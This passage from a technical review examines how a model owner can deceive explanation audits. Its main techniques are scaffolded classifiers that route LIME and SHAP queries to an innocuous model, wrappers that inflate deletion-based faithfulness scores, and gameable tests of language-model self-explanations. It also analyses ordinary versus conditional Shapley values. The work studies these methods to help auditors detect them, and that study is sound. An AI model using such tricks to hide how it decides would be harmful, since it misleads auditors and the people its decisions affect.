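where $R$ is the share of a class that the detector finds and $P$ is the share of its finds that really belong to that class. A perfect detector scores 1. The score also depends on how common the class is: if one input in ten belongs to it, a detector that tosses a coin scores only about 0.17. A score of 0.45 can therefore be well above guessing.

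With poor detectors, both explainers correctly ranked race first. LIME continued to do so until the detector's score approached 0.8, then failed abruptly. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45, but gradually, and only a very accurate detector kept race out of its explanations completely.

LIME's results probably change abruptly in part because the experiment counts only which feature ranks first. Suppose the detector misses a random share $m$ of LIME's noisy copies. Race then keeps roughly $m$ times the coefficient it would have without the disguise, and the innocuous feature gets $1-m$ times a coefficient of the same size. The innocuous feature overtakes race when $m$ falls below one half, and this happens for nearly every defendant at about the same time. At $m=0.3$ race would no longer rank first, but its coefficient would still be around 0.13 in size, well above the zeros of the unused features.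 An auditor who looks at the size of the coefficients can therefore notice an imperfect disguise that would be missed by looking only at the ranking. SHAP's spliced inputs vary more from case to case in how odd they look, which would explain why SHAP fails for one group of defendants at a time.

### Changing the explainer's settings

The deception on COMPAS worked equally well when Slack and colleagues changed LIME's settings, even though the owner had trained the detector against the defaults. They varied the kernel width $\sigma$, which controls how fast a copy's weight falls with distance, from $0.15\sqrt{M}$ to $0.95\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the number of features and the default is $0.75\sqrt{M}$. They also changed the way LIME measures distance. These settings change only how much each output counts, so if nearly all the outputs come from $\psi$, reweighting them will not bring race back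 into the explanation.

Changing SHAP's background data did not weaken the deception, even though these data determine the queries. Using five or fifteen cluster centres instead of ten made no difference. A background in which every feature is zero made the deception stronger, presumably because inputs partly filled with zeros look even less like real defendants.

Classifiers built to deceive LIME were ineffective against SHAP, and those built to deceive SHAP had mixed success against LIME. A detector trained on LIME's noisy copies learns to recognize noise, such as a fraction in a column that should contain only 0 or 1. SHAP's splices consist largely of ordinary values, so such a detector probably mistakes many of them for real cases, and the classifier then returns $f$'s prediction.

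Running both LIME and SHAP takes little effort, but it works only against an owner who prepared for one of them. An owner who expects an auditor to run both can combine a LIME detector and a SHAP detector in one classifier, as Mia and Pritom (2025) did in *Explainable but Vulnerable*. Their classifier hid the protected feature from both explainers.

### Repeating the experiments

In the closest replication, *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) ran the original code on COMPAS with slight changes and obtained nearly identical results. LIME failed sharply above an F1 score of about 0.75, while SHAP failed gradually from about 0.5. They proposed multiplying the two explainers' scores as a sturdier test. Their work confirms that the published method produces the published numbers. Because they reused the code, however, they could not detect a mistake in it or show how much the results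 depend on one way of building the classifier.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, rebuilt the classifiers for all three data sets, used twenty cluster centres as SHAP's background data instead of ten, and repeated everything ten times. They also measured the detector's accuracy directly, by averaging the share of real cases and the share of queries that it classified correctly. Its accuracy was 99% on every data set against LIME but ranged from 71% to 85% against SHAP, which fits the earlier finding that splices are harder to recognise than noisy copies.

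Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, rebuilt the classifiers again and measured how well the sensitive feature alone predicts their outputs on real cases. For each case, they found the most similar cases by race or gender only and predicted the classifier's output from its outputs on those cases. This measures how closely the classifier's decisions on real cases follow the biased rule, which is much the same thing that fidelity measures, though the method differs slightly.

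The next table compares the versions built to fool SHAP. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for one unrelated feature and the second is for two.

| Data set | Fidelity, 2020 | Fidelity, 2023 | Detector accuracy, 2023 | Outputs predicted from the sensitive feature, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 91% | 93%, 91% | 82% | 97%, 96% |
| Communities and Crime | 75% | 97%, 99% | 85% | 99%, 96% |
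| German Credit | 80% | 83% | 71% | 99% |

The figures for COMPAS agree fairly well, but those for Communities and Crime do not. With 199 test communities, chance could explain a difference of a few points from 75%, but not one of more than twenty. The cause is unclear, though the different background data may have contributed. The 75% from 2020 seems to reflect one particular build rather than a limit on what an owner can achieve, so an auditor should not assume that an owner who disguises a classifier must give up a quarter of its biased decisions.

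It is harder to tell whether the high-fidelity versions hid race as well as the original did. Carmichael and Scheirer scored each explanation by how closely its ranking matched the features the classifier actually used on real cases. For LIME on COMPAS, scaffolding lowered the score from 0.31 to 0.23 with one unrelated feature and to 0.10 with two. For SHAP on German Credit, it lowered the score from 0.24 to 0.12. But for SHAP on Communities and Crime, the score was only 0.08 without deception and 0.07 with it. The score had little room to fall, so the small drop is weak evidence of how well the deception worked.

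The ten classifiers that Rawal and colleagues rebuilt also defeated two other perturbation measures. These take an explanation that names one feature as most important, alter either that feature or the remaining ones, and record how much the output changes. A good measure should rate an explanation that names race or gender above one that names an innocuous feature. The two measures failed to do this in half of the comparisons. An auditor who checks a doubtful explanation by perturbing the inputs again can therefore get a second wrong answer.

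### Beyond three small tables

The original experiments are limited by small data sets and biased models that use a single feature. Only the unbiased model for German Credit relies on a real column, and the result for LIME was a little weaker there.

Using the extreme $f$ does not necessarily make the attack look more effective than it would be with a realistic model. A biased model that uses only race often disagrees with an innocent one, and each disagreement on a real case changes the SHAP shares in a way the owner does not want. A realistic biased model would also use income and credit history and would often agree with the innocent model, so the owner would have less to hide. But race would also stand out less in an honest explanation of such a model, so experiments on it need a careful comparison with the explanation of $f$ alone.

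Mia and Pritom trained logistic regression, boosted decision trees and two small neural networks on four cybersecurity tables, covering phishing, malware, network intrusion and fraudulent shops. The tables range from 1,140 rows to more than 200,000. In each table, they chose a feature to protect, such as whether a website uses HTTPS. They trained the biased model with that feature and the innocent model without it.

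The researchers report that the deception worked for every table and every type of model. In the example they describe in detail, a neural network that recognises fraudulent shops, LIME had always ranked the protected feature third, but after scaffolding the feature dropped out of the top five. SHAP had ranked it first in more than 60% of cases and afterwards ranked it lower. The deception worked even though the researchers had removed features that were strongly correlated with others, and broken correlations are one of the main clues a detector uses.

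Their evidence that the biased model was still making the decisions is weaker. They show that the scaffolded classifiers were about as accurate as the original models at spotting malicious cases. But a model trained without the protected feature may be nearly as accurate, so the classifier could have used the innocent model much of the time without a visible loss of accuracy. They note that their combined detector often selects the innocent model. On the intrusion data it flagged 256 test cases, a little under a tenth of the total. Measuring fidelity as Slack and colleagues did would have settled whether the biased model was still making the decisions.

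Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) produced similar explanations without a detector. In *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations*, they altered neural networks so that LIME's explanations hid the features that decided the outcome. Their method, Makrut, exploits the difference between a model's predicted class (the hard label) and its confidence in each class (the soft label). Retraining can shift the confidence scores that LIME's regression uses without changing the predicted classes.

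When Mia and Pritom tried Makrut on the intrusion data, the average importance of a feature recording failed logins fell from 0.35 to 0.14, and its rank fell from first to third. The alteration also lowered the network's F1 score for detecting intrusions from about 82% to 77%. Performance on the other datasets stayed about the same. A network altered this way has no hidden switch between two models, so a search for one would find nothing.

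*Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (2024) points out that scaffolding also requires access to the underlying data set to train the detector, and proposes a method that doesn't need this access. The owner starts with scores that ignore the protected feature, then swaps the scores of neighbouring candidates in the ranking according to that feature. In Mia and Pritom's test on phishing data, one variant moved the protected feature from second place to the bottom of SHAP's list, with a share near zero, while two more aggressive variants failed to hide it.

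None of these experiments tested a scaffolded classifier on images or on a large neural network. A detector might easily recognize LIME's image inputs, because LIME hides patches of a picture and the results look unlike most photographs. But the published success rates and fidelity figures come from tabular data, so an auditor cannot use them to determine how often the deception would succeed on photographs.

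## Deletion tests face the same problem

An auditor who doubts an explanation can check it by deleting features. If SHAP attributes a refused loan to a coin toss, deleting the coin toss should change the decision and deleting race should not. But a scaffolded classifier can also use its innocent model for the deletion queries.

### Deleting features from the two applicants

The first of the two invented loan applicants is (1, 1, 1) in the order race, coin, age, and SHAP attributed this applicant's refusal entirely to the coin. As before, $f$ copies race, $\psi$ copies the coin, and the detector flags every input except the applicant's own. The auditor deletes a feature by setting it to its reference value, 0.

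| Deleted | Query (race, coin, age) | Model that answers | Output | Output if the lender used $f$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| race | (0, 1, 1) | $\psi$ | 1 | 0 |
| coin | (1, 0, 1) | $\psi$ | 0 | 1 |
| age | (1, 1, 0) | $\psi$ | 1 | 1 |

The output before any deletion is 1, and only deleting the coin changes it, so the deletion test agrees with SHAP's false explanation. This agreement gives the auditor no new evidence, because SHAP's calculation for the same applicant also includes all three queries. Reporting SHAP and the deletion test as two independent methods would count the same outputs twice.

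The false confirmation depends on the detector catching the altered inputs. If it mistakes (0, 1, 1) for a real case, $f$ returns 0 and the test shows that race matters. If it misses (1, 0, 1), $f$ returns 1 and the coin no longer seems to matter. Deleting race changes only one value, so in a table with many columns this query may be more likely to reach $f$ than most of SHAP's queries.

Even a perfect detector does not protect the lender for every applicant. The second applicant was (1, 0, 1), with the reference (0, 1, 0), and here $f$ refuses the loan while $\psi$ would grant it. Deleting race gives (0, 0, 1), which $\psi$ answers with 0, so the output falls by 1. Deleting age has the same effect, and deleting the coin changes nothing. In general, write $\Delta_i(g)$ for the fall in the output of a model $g$ when the auditor deletes feature $i$. If the detector flags every altered input,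 then

$$\Delta_i(e)=\Delta_i(\psi)+f(x)-\psi(x).$$

SHAP divides the disagreement between the two models by the number of features, whereas a deletion test adds all of it to every feature's score. With a hundred features, the auditor would see the decision flip after deleting race, but also after deleting almost any feature that neither model uses, which should make the auditor suspicious. With only three features, the same pattern is weak evidence, because an honest rule that refuses only applicants whose race and age are both 1 would give the second applicant the same scores. The two models agree on the first applicant, so the extra term is zero and the scores look normal.

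### A wrapper for text classifiers

Hsia and colleagues built a similar switch for text classifiers to find out how far it could raise comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Their wrapper contains a detector that classifies each text as whole, reduced to the highlighted words, or stripped of them. For the two kinds of fragment, the detector also predicts which class the original model gave the whole text. The wrapper passes whole texts to the original model. If the detector labels a text as the highlighted words of a review that the model classified as positive, the wrapper outputs full confidence in "positive". If it labels the text as the rest of such a review, the wrapper outputs zero confidence in "positive".

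This is enough to control both scores. Let $c$ be the model's confidence in its predicted class for the whole text, $a$ its confidence given only the highlighted words, and $b$ its confidence given the rest. With the sign of sufficiency reversed, as Hsia and colleagues define it,

$$\text{comprehensiveness}+\text{sufficiency}=(c-b)+(a-c)=a-b.$$

The confidence in the whole text cancels out, so the sum depends only on how the model treats fragments. Since $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 1, the sum cannot exceed 1. A wrapper with a perfect detector reaches this maximum by setting $a=1$ and $b=0$. In the movie review example, where $c$ was 0.7, comprehensiveness would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 and sufficiency would be 0.3.

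Hsia and colleagues tested the wrapper on five data sets from the ERASER benchmark. The table covers two of them, Movies (film reviews) and BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage). Each method highlighted the top 10% of the words. "Attention" ranks words by weights inside the network, and "random" picks them by chance. Each cell shows the score without the wrapper, then with it.

| Highlighting method | Movies, comprehensiveness | Movies, sum | BoolQ, comprehensiveness | BoolQ, sum |
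|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18, 0.89 | 0.07, 0.80 | 0.05, 0.59 | 0.04, 0.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26, 0.83 | 0.18, 0.74 | 0.03, 0.73 | 0.04, 0.98 |
| LIME | 0.38, 0.82 | 0.37, 0.82 | 0.09, 0.73 | 0.16, 1.00 |
| Random | 0.01, 0.65 | −0.05, 0.77 | 0.01, 0.65 | −0.05, 0.77 |

The average summed score rose from 0.14 to 0.78 on Movies and from 0.05 to 0.88 on BoolQ, while the classifiers' F1 scores on the actual task stayed at 92.4 and 58.4. Hsia and colleagues report that the detector recognised an average of 99% of whole texts across data sets and highlighting methods, so the original model still made nearly all the real predictions.

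Most of the gain was in comprehensiveness. The original Movies model was still 77.7% confident on average without the highlighted words, which left a lot of room to lower $b$. It was already 85.8% confident with only those words, which left little room to raise $a$. The gains also depended on the detector's accuracy. For LIME on BoolQ, the detector was 99.8% accurate and the sum reached 1.00. For gradients on Evidence Inference, a data set of questions about medical trials, the detector was 77.5% accurate and the sum was 0.51.

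With the wrapper, random highlights scored higher than any genuine method without it. The published figures for random highlights are identical for Movies and BoolQ, which looks like a copying error. The paper's chart of average confidences for Movies shows 64.8% for random highlights and 94.8% for the remaining words, which implies a sum of −0.30 without the wrapper rather than the published −0.05. The finding does not depend on those figures, because on MultiRC, another reading comprehension data set, random highlights scored 0.47 with the wrapper and no genuine method exceeded 0.11 without it.

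### Hiding discrimination and inflating a score

The two constructions use the same mechanism for different aims. Slack and colleagues wanted to change the explanation so that an auditor would overlook the classifier's use of race. Hsia and colleagues kept the predictions and highlighted words the same and changed only the score, which could move a method up a leaderboard.

The wrapper alone would be a poor way to hide discrimination, because if an explainer correctly highlights "she" in a loan application, the wrapper makes that highlight look even more important. But a dishonest lender could supply a highlighting method that always picks harmless words and use the wrapper to give those words excellent scores. Hsia and colleagues mention this danger without testing it, but their results for random highlights suggest that it would work, since those highlights were also unrelated to how the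 model made its predictions. An auditor should therefore not accept a high deletion score as evidence for an explanation supplied by the model's owner.

The experiments are less informative about an auditor who deletes one sensitive word. The detector learned to recognise texts that had lost a tenth of their words, or nine tenths. A loan application without one "she" reads almost normally, so the detector might classify it as unaltered and pass it to the original model. Hsia and colleagues note that their method may not work on altered texts that look like real ones.

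### Explanations chosen for their scores

Deletion scores can also rise without any change to the model. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) searched for the words that scored best. Their search starts with a random selection, swaps words and keeps any change that improves the score. With about 1,000 runs of the model per explanation, it reached a comprehensiveness of 0.73 on BoolQ, against 0.52 for LIME. Random search, which tries random selections and keeps the best one, beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

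Such a search finds the words whose removal affects the model most, which is a reasonable definition of importance. But the score can't independently check the explanation, because the search used that score to choose it. If the classifier is scaffolded, the search will find the words that most affect the innocent model.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) goes further, optimising image explanations for a combined insertion and deletion score. A deletion curve tracks the model's output as the tester removes the highest-ranked pixels, and an insertion curve tracks it as the tester restores them. The paper evaluates its explanations with two ways of replacing pixels because earlier work had found these scores sensitive to such choices. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) also optimises the insertion score directly, then examines the network's internal features. The score can stay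 high even when the retained pixels produce the right answer through different features from those that supported the original prediction. A test that measures only the output doesn't detect this change.

Language models that explain their own answers in words pose a related problem. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) calls a test fully gameable if a model can get a perfect score with explanations that carry no information about which changes to the input mattered. One existing test changes the input and, if the prediction changes, checks that the explanation mentions the change to the input. The paper proves that this test is fully gameable on every data set. A model can pass every time by mentioning every change, because the test doesn't penalize mentioning changes that had no effect.

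Researchers still use the deletion scores. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) analyses one of them, comprehensiveness, and shows formally that, for a given explanation, the score depends on only two of the model's outputs, one for the full text and one for the text without the highlighted words. A model owner who can recognise the second text can therefore set the score without changing any of the model's decisions on real inputs.

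### A separate evaluator

If a model treats fragments specially, one solution is to give the fragments to another model. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proposes an evaluator called EVAL-X. It is trained on real cases with the correct labels, with each feature hidden with a probability of one half, so that it learns to predict the label from any subset of features. An explanation scores well if EVAL-X can predict the label from the highlighted features alone.

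EVAL-X was meant to expose explanations that encode the prediction, in which the choice of features reveals the answer regardless of their values. In one experiment, a network selected a single pixel from an image of a handwritten digit, and a second network, trained together with it, identified the digit from that pixel with 96.0% accuracy. The pixel's value doesn't contain enough information for that, but the first network had recognised the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position. EVAL-X, which had not learned this code, was right only 11.4% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. Training a new classifier on the selected pixels would not have exposed the encoding, because the new classifier could have learned the code too.

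Hsia and colleagues then found explanations that pass EVAL-X although they are unrelated to how the classifier works. They took the classifier's prediction for a film review and highlighted the review's words that were most typical of that class in the training data. They counted an explanation as failing if the evaluator's accuracy fell more than 10% below the classifier's 92.5%. Highlighting one word failed, with an accuracy of 61.5%, but ten words passed with 83.7% and a hundred reached 92.4%. Someone with access to the evaluator can pass with one word by choosing any word for which the evaluator returns the desired class. To test attacks without that access, Hsia and colleagues trained approximate copies of the evaluator on the same data. Explanations chosen with these copies passed if they had at least 50 words.

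In reply, *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) proved that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score does not encode. But below the maximum, an encoding explanation can score higher than one that doesn't encode. In one of the paper's examples, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fair coins. The label copies $a$ nine times out of ten if $c=1$, and copies $b$ nine times out of ten if $c=0$. An explanation that shows $a$ when $c=1$ and $b$ when $c=0$ always shows the coin that the label copies, but hides $c$, which determines which coin that is.

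Given $a$ alone, the evaluator expects the label to match it with a probability of 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5. The explanation shows $a$ only when the true probability is 0.9, so its average log-likelihood, where values nearer zero are better, is

$$0.9\ln 0.7+0.1\ln 0.3\approx-0.44.$$

The calculation for $b$ is the same. An honest explanation that always shows $a$ scores −0.61, and one that shows all three coins scores −0.33. Showing all three scores highest, but if the explanation may show only one feature, hiding $c$ scores better than honestly showing $a$. Puli and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for the information contained in the choice of features. They prove that honest explanations score higher if the penalty is large enough, but estimating the penalty in practice requires training more models, which can be wrong.

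Hase and colleagues point out a more basic problem for an auditor, which is that the evaluator is a different model from the one that makes the decisions. An evaluator trained on records of who repaid their loans can show whether race predicts repayment, but not whether the lender used race. Puli and colleagues distinguish explaining the data from explaining a model, for which the labels should come from the model itself. An evaluator trained on the invented lender's decisions about real applicants would show that race predicts every refusal, but it would score any other feature that closely tracks race just as highly.

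### Training on masked inputs

Another response is to train the model on texts with most of their words missing. Hase and colleagues argue that an ordinary model has learned nothing about such texts, so its predictions on them depend partly on chance factors such as its random starting weights. For each training text, they added a copy with 50% to 95% of its words hidden and kept the correct label. Accuracy on whole texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six data sets, while accuracy on masked texts improved by up to 22.9 points.

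Training on masked texts also lowered comprehensiveness, a deletion score, from 0.56 to 0.32 on BoolQ when Hase and colleagues chose explanations by random search. They explain that it is easier to push a model's confidence to an extreme with inputs it has never learned to handle. High scores on ordinary models can therefore be partly an artefact of unfamiliar inputs, even if the model's owner is honest.

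Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the idea to any amount of masking, from none to all of the words. They left half of each training batch unmasked and found no loss of performance on 16 data sets. They also tested statistically whether masked test texts produced the same kind of activity inside the network as masked validation texts. The test texts almost always did so after masked training, but often did not after ordinary training.

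This is a sensible improvement if the owner cooperates. It avoids the main weakness of retraining a model after deleting words, which is that the tester measures a different model from the one in use. But the owner has to choose this training before the audit, and an auditor who can only send queries can't run the statistical check, which needs access to the network's internals.

Even proof that the owner trained on masked texts would not rule out a switch. The training makes the model's answers to masked texts meaningful, but a detector can still easily distinguish a text full of placeholders from a whole one. A dishonest owner could train both $f$ and $\psi$ on masked texts and keep the detector. The auditor would then see a model that handles missing words well, even though every answer to a masked text came from $\psi$.

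## What it means to say that a model relies on a feature

For the first invented loan applicant, SHAP gave race a share of zero, although the lender had refused the loan because of race. SHAP calculated the share correctly for the function, but only one of the eight inputs it used was a real applicant, so the result did not answer the auditor's question.

"The model relies on race" can mean two things. A model relies on a feature across all inputs if changing that feature alone can change the output for some input the function accepts, even one nobody will ever submit. It relies on a feature on real cases if the feature affects the outputs for inputs it will actually receive. An auditor looking for discrimination cares about real cases, because outputs for artificial inputs don't decide whether anyone gets a loan.

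### Ordinary and conditional Shapley values

Shapley values can follow either sense, depending on how the calculation replaces the features it treats as missing. Let $x$ be the case to explain, $S$ the set of features it keeps, and $x'$ a random real case. The ordinary version, which the SHAP software estimates from background data, uses

$$v_{\text{ord}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{p(x')}\bigl[f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

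The conditional version averages only over real cases that share the kept values:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{p(x'\mid x_S)}\bigl[f(x')\bigr].$$

If the calculation keeps only a defendant's age, 45, the ordinary version fills in convictions from people of any age, while the conditional version uses only those of other 45-year-olds. Both versions then put $v$ into the same Shapley formula.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue for the conditional version in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*. If data with $n$ features vary in only $d$ directions, every real case satisfies $n-d$ equations of the form $\Psi_k(x)=0$. Adding a multiple of $\Psi_k$ to one of the model's inputs doesn't change its output for a real case, because the added term is zero. With $n$ inputs and $n-d$ equations, this produces an $n(n-d)$-dimensional family of functions that behave identically on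 the data manifold. Frye and colleagues call this family an equivalence class.

The bank that added $1000\,(0.4\,\text{income}-\text{taxes})$ to its score moved to another member of such a class. For a linear model, a feature's ordinary share is its coefficient times its distance from the average. If an applicant's income is 10 units above average, and taxes are therefore 4 units above average, income gets a share of 1 and taxes get 0 under the original score. Under the altered score, the shares are 4,001 and −4,000, although the bank treats every real applicant as before. The conditional shares are the same under both scores. If gender is unrelated to income, they are 0.5 each for income and taxes, because knowing either one reveals the other.

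A scaffolded classifier with a perfect detector is in the same class as the biased model inside it, so the two have exactly the same conditional Shapley values. Their ordinary Shapley values can be very different.

### A model with no input for gender

Frye and colleagues use the same reasoning to show how a model can lose its gender input and keep its bias. Let $x_1$ be gender, and suppose the other features determine it, so that $x_1=\tilde\Psi(x_2,\dots,x_n)$ for every real case. Substituting this into any model $f$ gives

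$$\tilde f(x_2,\dots,x_n)=f\bigl(\tilde\Psi(x_2,\dots,x_n),\,x_2,\dots,x_n\bigr).$$

The models $\tilde f$ and $f$ give every real applicant the same output. But $\tilde f$ doesn't read the gender column, so $v_{\text{ord}}(S\cup\{1\})=v_{\text{ord}}(S)$ for every $S$, and gender's ordinary share for $\tilde f$ is zero. Gender's conditional share is the same for both models, because the real applicants of each gender get the same outputs from both.

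Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) had already described this substitution in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, and concluded that the new model should be "no less legally suspect" than the old one. They say that other features commonly reveal a protected characteristic in part, but are unlikely to reveal it completely.

Frye and colleagues tested the idea on census records of about 49,000 people from 1994. They trained a neural network to predict from 13 features whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and it was right for 85% of test cases. They then trained it further with an added penalty,

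$$\alpha\,\bigl|f(x\text{ with sex}=1)-f(x\text{ with sex}=0)\bigr|,$$

which discourages any change in output when only the recorded sex changes. The resulting network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people and was equally accurate. Its ordinary Shapley value for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero. The conditional values for the two networks were similar.

Frye and colleagues conclude that the ordinary values hid a dependence on sex. But the new network could instead have stopped using sex and still agreed with the original on 98.5% of cases, if the original network's use of sex had seldom changed a prediction. The conditional value does not rule this out, since it would stay above zero for any network that used features correlated with sex.

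### Credit for features the model never uses

That last property is the main objection to conditional values. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat a program's inputs as the causes of its output, regardless of what causes what in the world. To measure an input's effect, one sets it to a value and leaves the others with their usual distribution. This gives the ordinary value function. The conditional one also reflects associations between inputs, because learning that a person is 45 changes what one expects of their other features. Janzing and colleagues therefore think SHAP's software should use the ordinary version, as it does.

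Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, give a small example. The model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, so it ignores $x_2$. Each feature is 0 or 1 equally often, and the two agree with probability $p$. For the case (1, 1), the conditional averages are 1/2 when nothing is known, $p$ when only $x_2$ is known, and 1 whenever $x_1$ is known. The unused feature's share is therefore

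$$\phi_2=\tfrac12\left(p-\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac12\,(1-1)=\tfrac12\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

Suppose $x_1$ records a previous default and $x_2$ is gender. The ordinary shares are 0.5 for defaults and 0 for gender, but at $p=0.9$ defaults get 0.3 and gender gets 0.2. An auditor could then accuse a lender of using gender when its model uses only previous defaults.

Conditional values can even rank an unused feature first. Taufiq and colleagues simulated two continuous features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that copies one of them. The unused feature ranked first in more than 30% of 500 cases. This happens when the used feature lies between its average and the value that the unused feature predicts for it. The researchers calculated the conditional distributions exactly, so estimation errors can't explain the result.

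Experiments can't settle which definition is right. Janzing and colleagues fitted linear models to measurements from smartphone sensors and found that ordinary values came closer to the correct shares than conditional ones did. But they defined the correct share as the coefficient times the distance from the average, which already assumes the all-inputs sense. In *Variable importance without impossible data*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022) argue more generally that attribution methods differ mainly in their definitions, so testing which method recovers the "true" attributions will not show which definition is best.

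Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) conclude in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and simulated applicants who changed their highest-ranked features to the average value. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the applicants followed the ranking by ordinary values. A rejected applicant who wants to know what to change should therefore prefer ordinary values, since changing a feature the model ignores does not change the prediction.

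In another experiment, Chen and colleagues predicted deaths within five years from health survey data on 25,535 people. They left body mass index out of the model but included waist circumference and three other features. Body mass index got an ordinary share of zero and a conditional share above zero. Janzing and colleagues consider such a result an error. Chen and colleagues suggest it could reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its owner excluded, though they add that simpler correlation checks could do the same.

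The dispute over which version of Shapley values to use continues. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) considers the conditional version appropriate for asking which features carry information about a prediction, rather than what happens when someone changes them. Sarpong and Commey want every paper that reports Shapley values to name the version it computed. An auditor should ask lenders to do the same for any explanation they submit.

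### Three models to compare

The table shows what each version reports about three models whose real behaviour is known.

| Model | Does the sensitive feature affect real decisions? | Ordinary share | Conditional share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded classifier with a perfect detector | Yes | Often near zero | Same as for the biased model alone |
| Model that reconstructs gender from other features | Yes, through those features | Zero | Above zero |
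| Honest model that extrapolates badly | No | Can be large | Above zero if the feature is correlated with one the model uses |

Strictly speaking, the scaffolded classifier relies on race in both senses, since it uses $f$ for some of the inputs it accepts. The conditional share depends only on real cases, so it is a better answer to the auditor's question than the ordinary share.

Correlated columns can still distort conditional values in practice. Taufiq and colleagues built scaffolded classifiers for COMPAS and for Communities and Crime, but had $\psi$ use columns correlated with race. On both data sets, one of those columns ranked first by estimated conditional value more often than race did. With a perfect detector, exact values would not give such a column a larger share than race in the same direction, because race determines the output on a real case and the column is only correlated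 with race. Some of the failure therefore probably came from errors in the estimates or the detector.

If a model reconstructs gender without reading the gender column, the ordinary Shapley share for gender is zero, which is correct but would mislead an auditor. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) makes this point about redlining, in which a lender refuses people from certain neighbourhoods. If the algorithm doesn't use the protected feature, a Shapley value that works by changing inputs can only give that feature zero. The paper proposes a measure that compares each person with similar people in the data and can give an unused feature some importance. When Mase and colleagues apply it to COMPAS scores, race can receive importance even though the developers trained the algorithm without it. They acknowledge that giving importance to a feature the model doesn't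 use is controversial.

However, a conditional share above zero doesn't show that the model reconstructs anything. If $x_1$ in the example with $p=0.9$ were the applicant's form of address instead of a previous default, the model would be using a stand-in for gender, and gender's share would still be 0.2. The calculation uses only how often the columns agree, so someone has to judge whether the lender had a legitimate reason to use the column that determined the decision.

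Partial stand-ins raise a further difficulty, which Lipton and colleagues illustrate with simulated hiring data. Past employers had hired on work experience alone, which averaged 5 years for women and 11 for men. A model trained to bring the hiring rates of men and women closer together, with access to gender only during training, learned to use hair length. It rejected some short-haired women whom a rule based on experience would have hired, and it helped some long-haired men. Gender explains why the model uses hair length, but the model treats a short-haired woman much as it treats a short-haired man. Neither Shapley value expresses both facts well in a single number for gender.

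Hooker and Mentch (2019) show in *Please Stop Permuting Features* how a perturbation test can make a model look suspect even when its owner has done nothing wrong. They generated 200 cases in which the outcome was $x_1$ plus a little noise. A second feature, $x_2$, had no effect on the outcome but was strongly correlated with $x_1$. A random forest trained on these cases depended almost entirely on $x_1$ where there were data. Outside that region, its predictions depended on both features because each tree extended an average from one end of the data or the other.

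Hooker and Mentch then examined a test that shuffles the values of one feature among the cases. Shuffling $x_2$ moves many cases into the empty region, so $x_2$ appears important. They compared this to a model that includes gender and pregnancy, where shuffling would make the tester ask about pregnant men as often as pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) counts SHAP among the methods with this weakness.

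The forest relies on $x_2$ across all inputs, but this has almost no effect on real cases. Conditional values don't use inputs from the empty region, but they would also give $x_2$ some of the attribution because it is correlated with $x_1$. Both versions can therefore make a model look suspicious even if it wasn't built to deceive.

Conditional values do better when the splices themselves cause the errors. Frye and colleagues simulated cases with 20 features that normally agree, apart from noise, and made 1% of the cases outliers by reversing their first five features. A model identified the outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the largest shares. Ordinary values failed to do so for about a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, because splicing normal cases together created new outliers, which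 the model flagged. Conditional values made far fewer mistakes.

### When no real case separates two features

Suppose that a lender's data contains two racial groups of equal size, each living in a different neighbourhood. One model refuses applicants based on race, and another based on neighbourhood.

| Race, neighbourhood | In the data? | Output of the race model | Output of the neighbourhood model |
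|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | No | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | No | 0 | 1 |

The models agree on every real case, so no amount of real data can show which one the lender uses. This is the overlap problem, and also the limiting case ($p=1$) of the earlier example, which Janzing and colleagues use against conditional values. For the applicant (1, 1), conditional values give race and neighbourhood 0.25 each under both models. Ordinary values give 0.5 to the feature the model uses and 0 to the other, but this result depends on the model's outputs for the two combinations that never occur.

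Other measures don't remove the difficulty. Borgonovo and colleagues propose shuffling only the part of a feature that the other features can't predict. In this example, neighbourhood predicts race perfectly, so there is nothing to shuffle and both features would score zero.

Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise called ManifoldShap, which makes ordinary splices and discards those that fall outside the data manifold. In their simulation with a correlation of 0.85, it ranked the unused feature first in only 4% of cases. But in the lender's data, it would discard both mixed combinations and give each feature 0.25, the same as the conditional version. It can distinguish the features only if some mixed combinations lie on the manifold.

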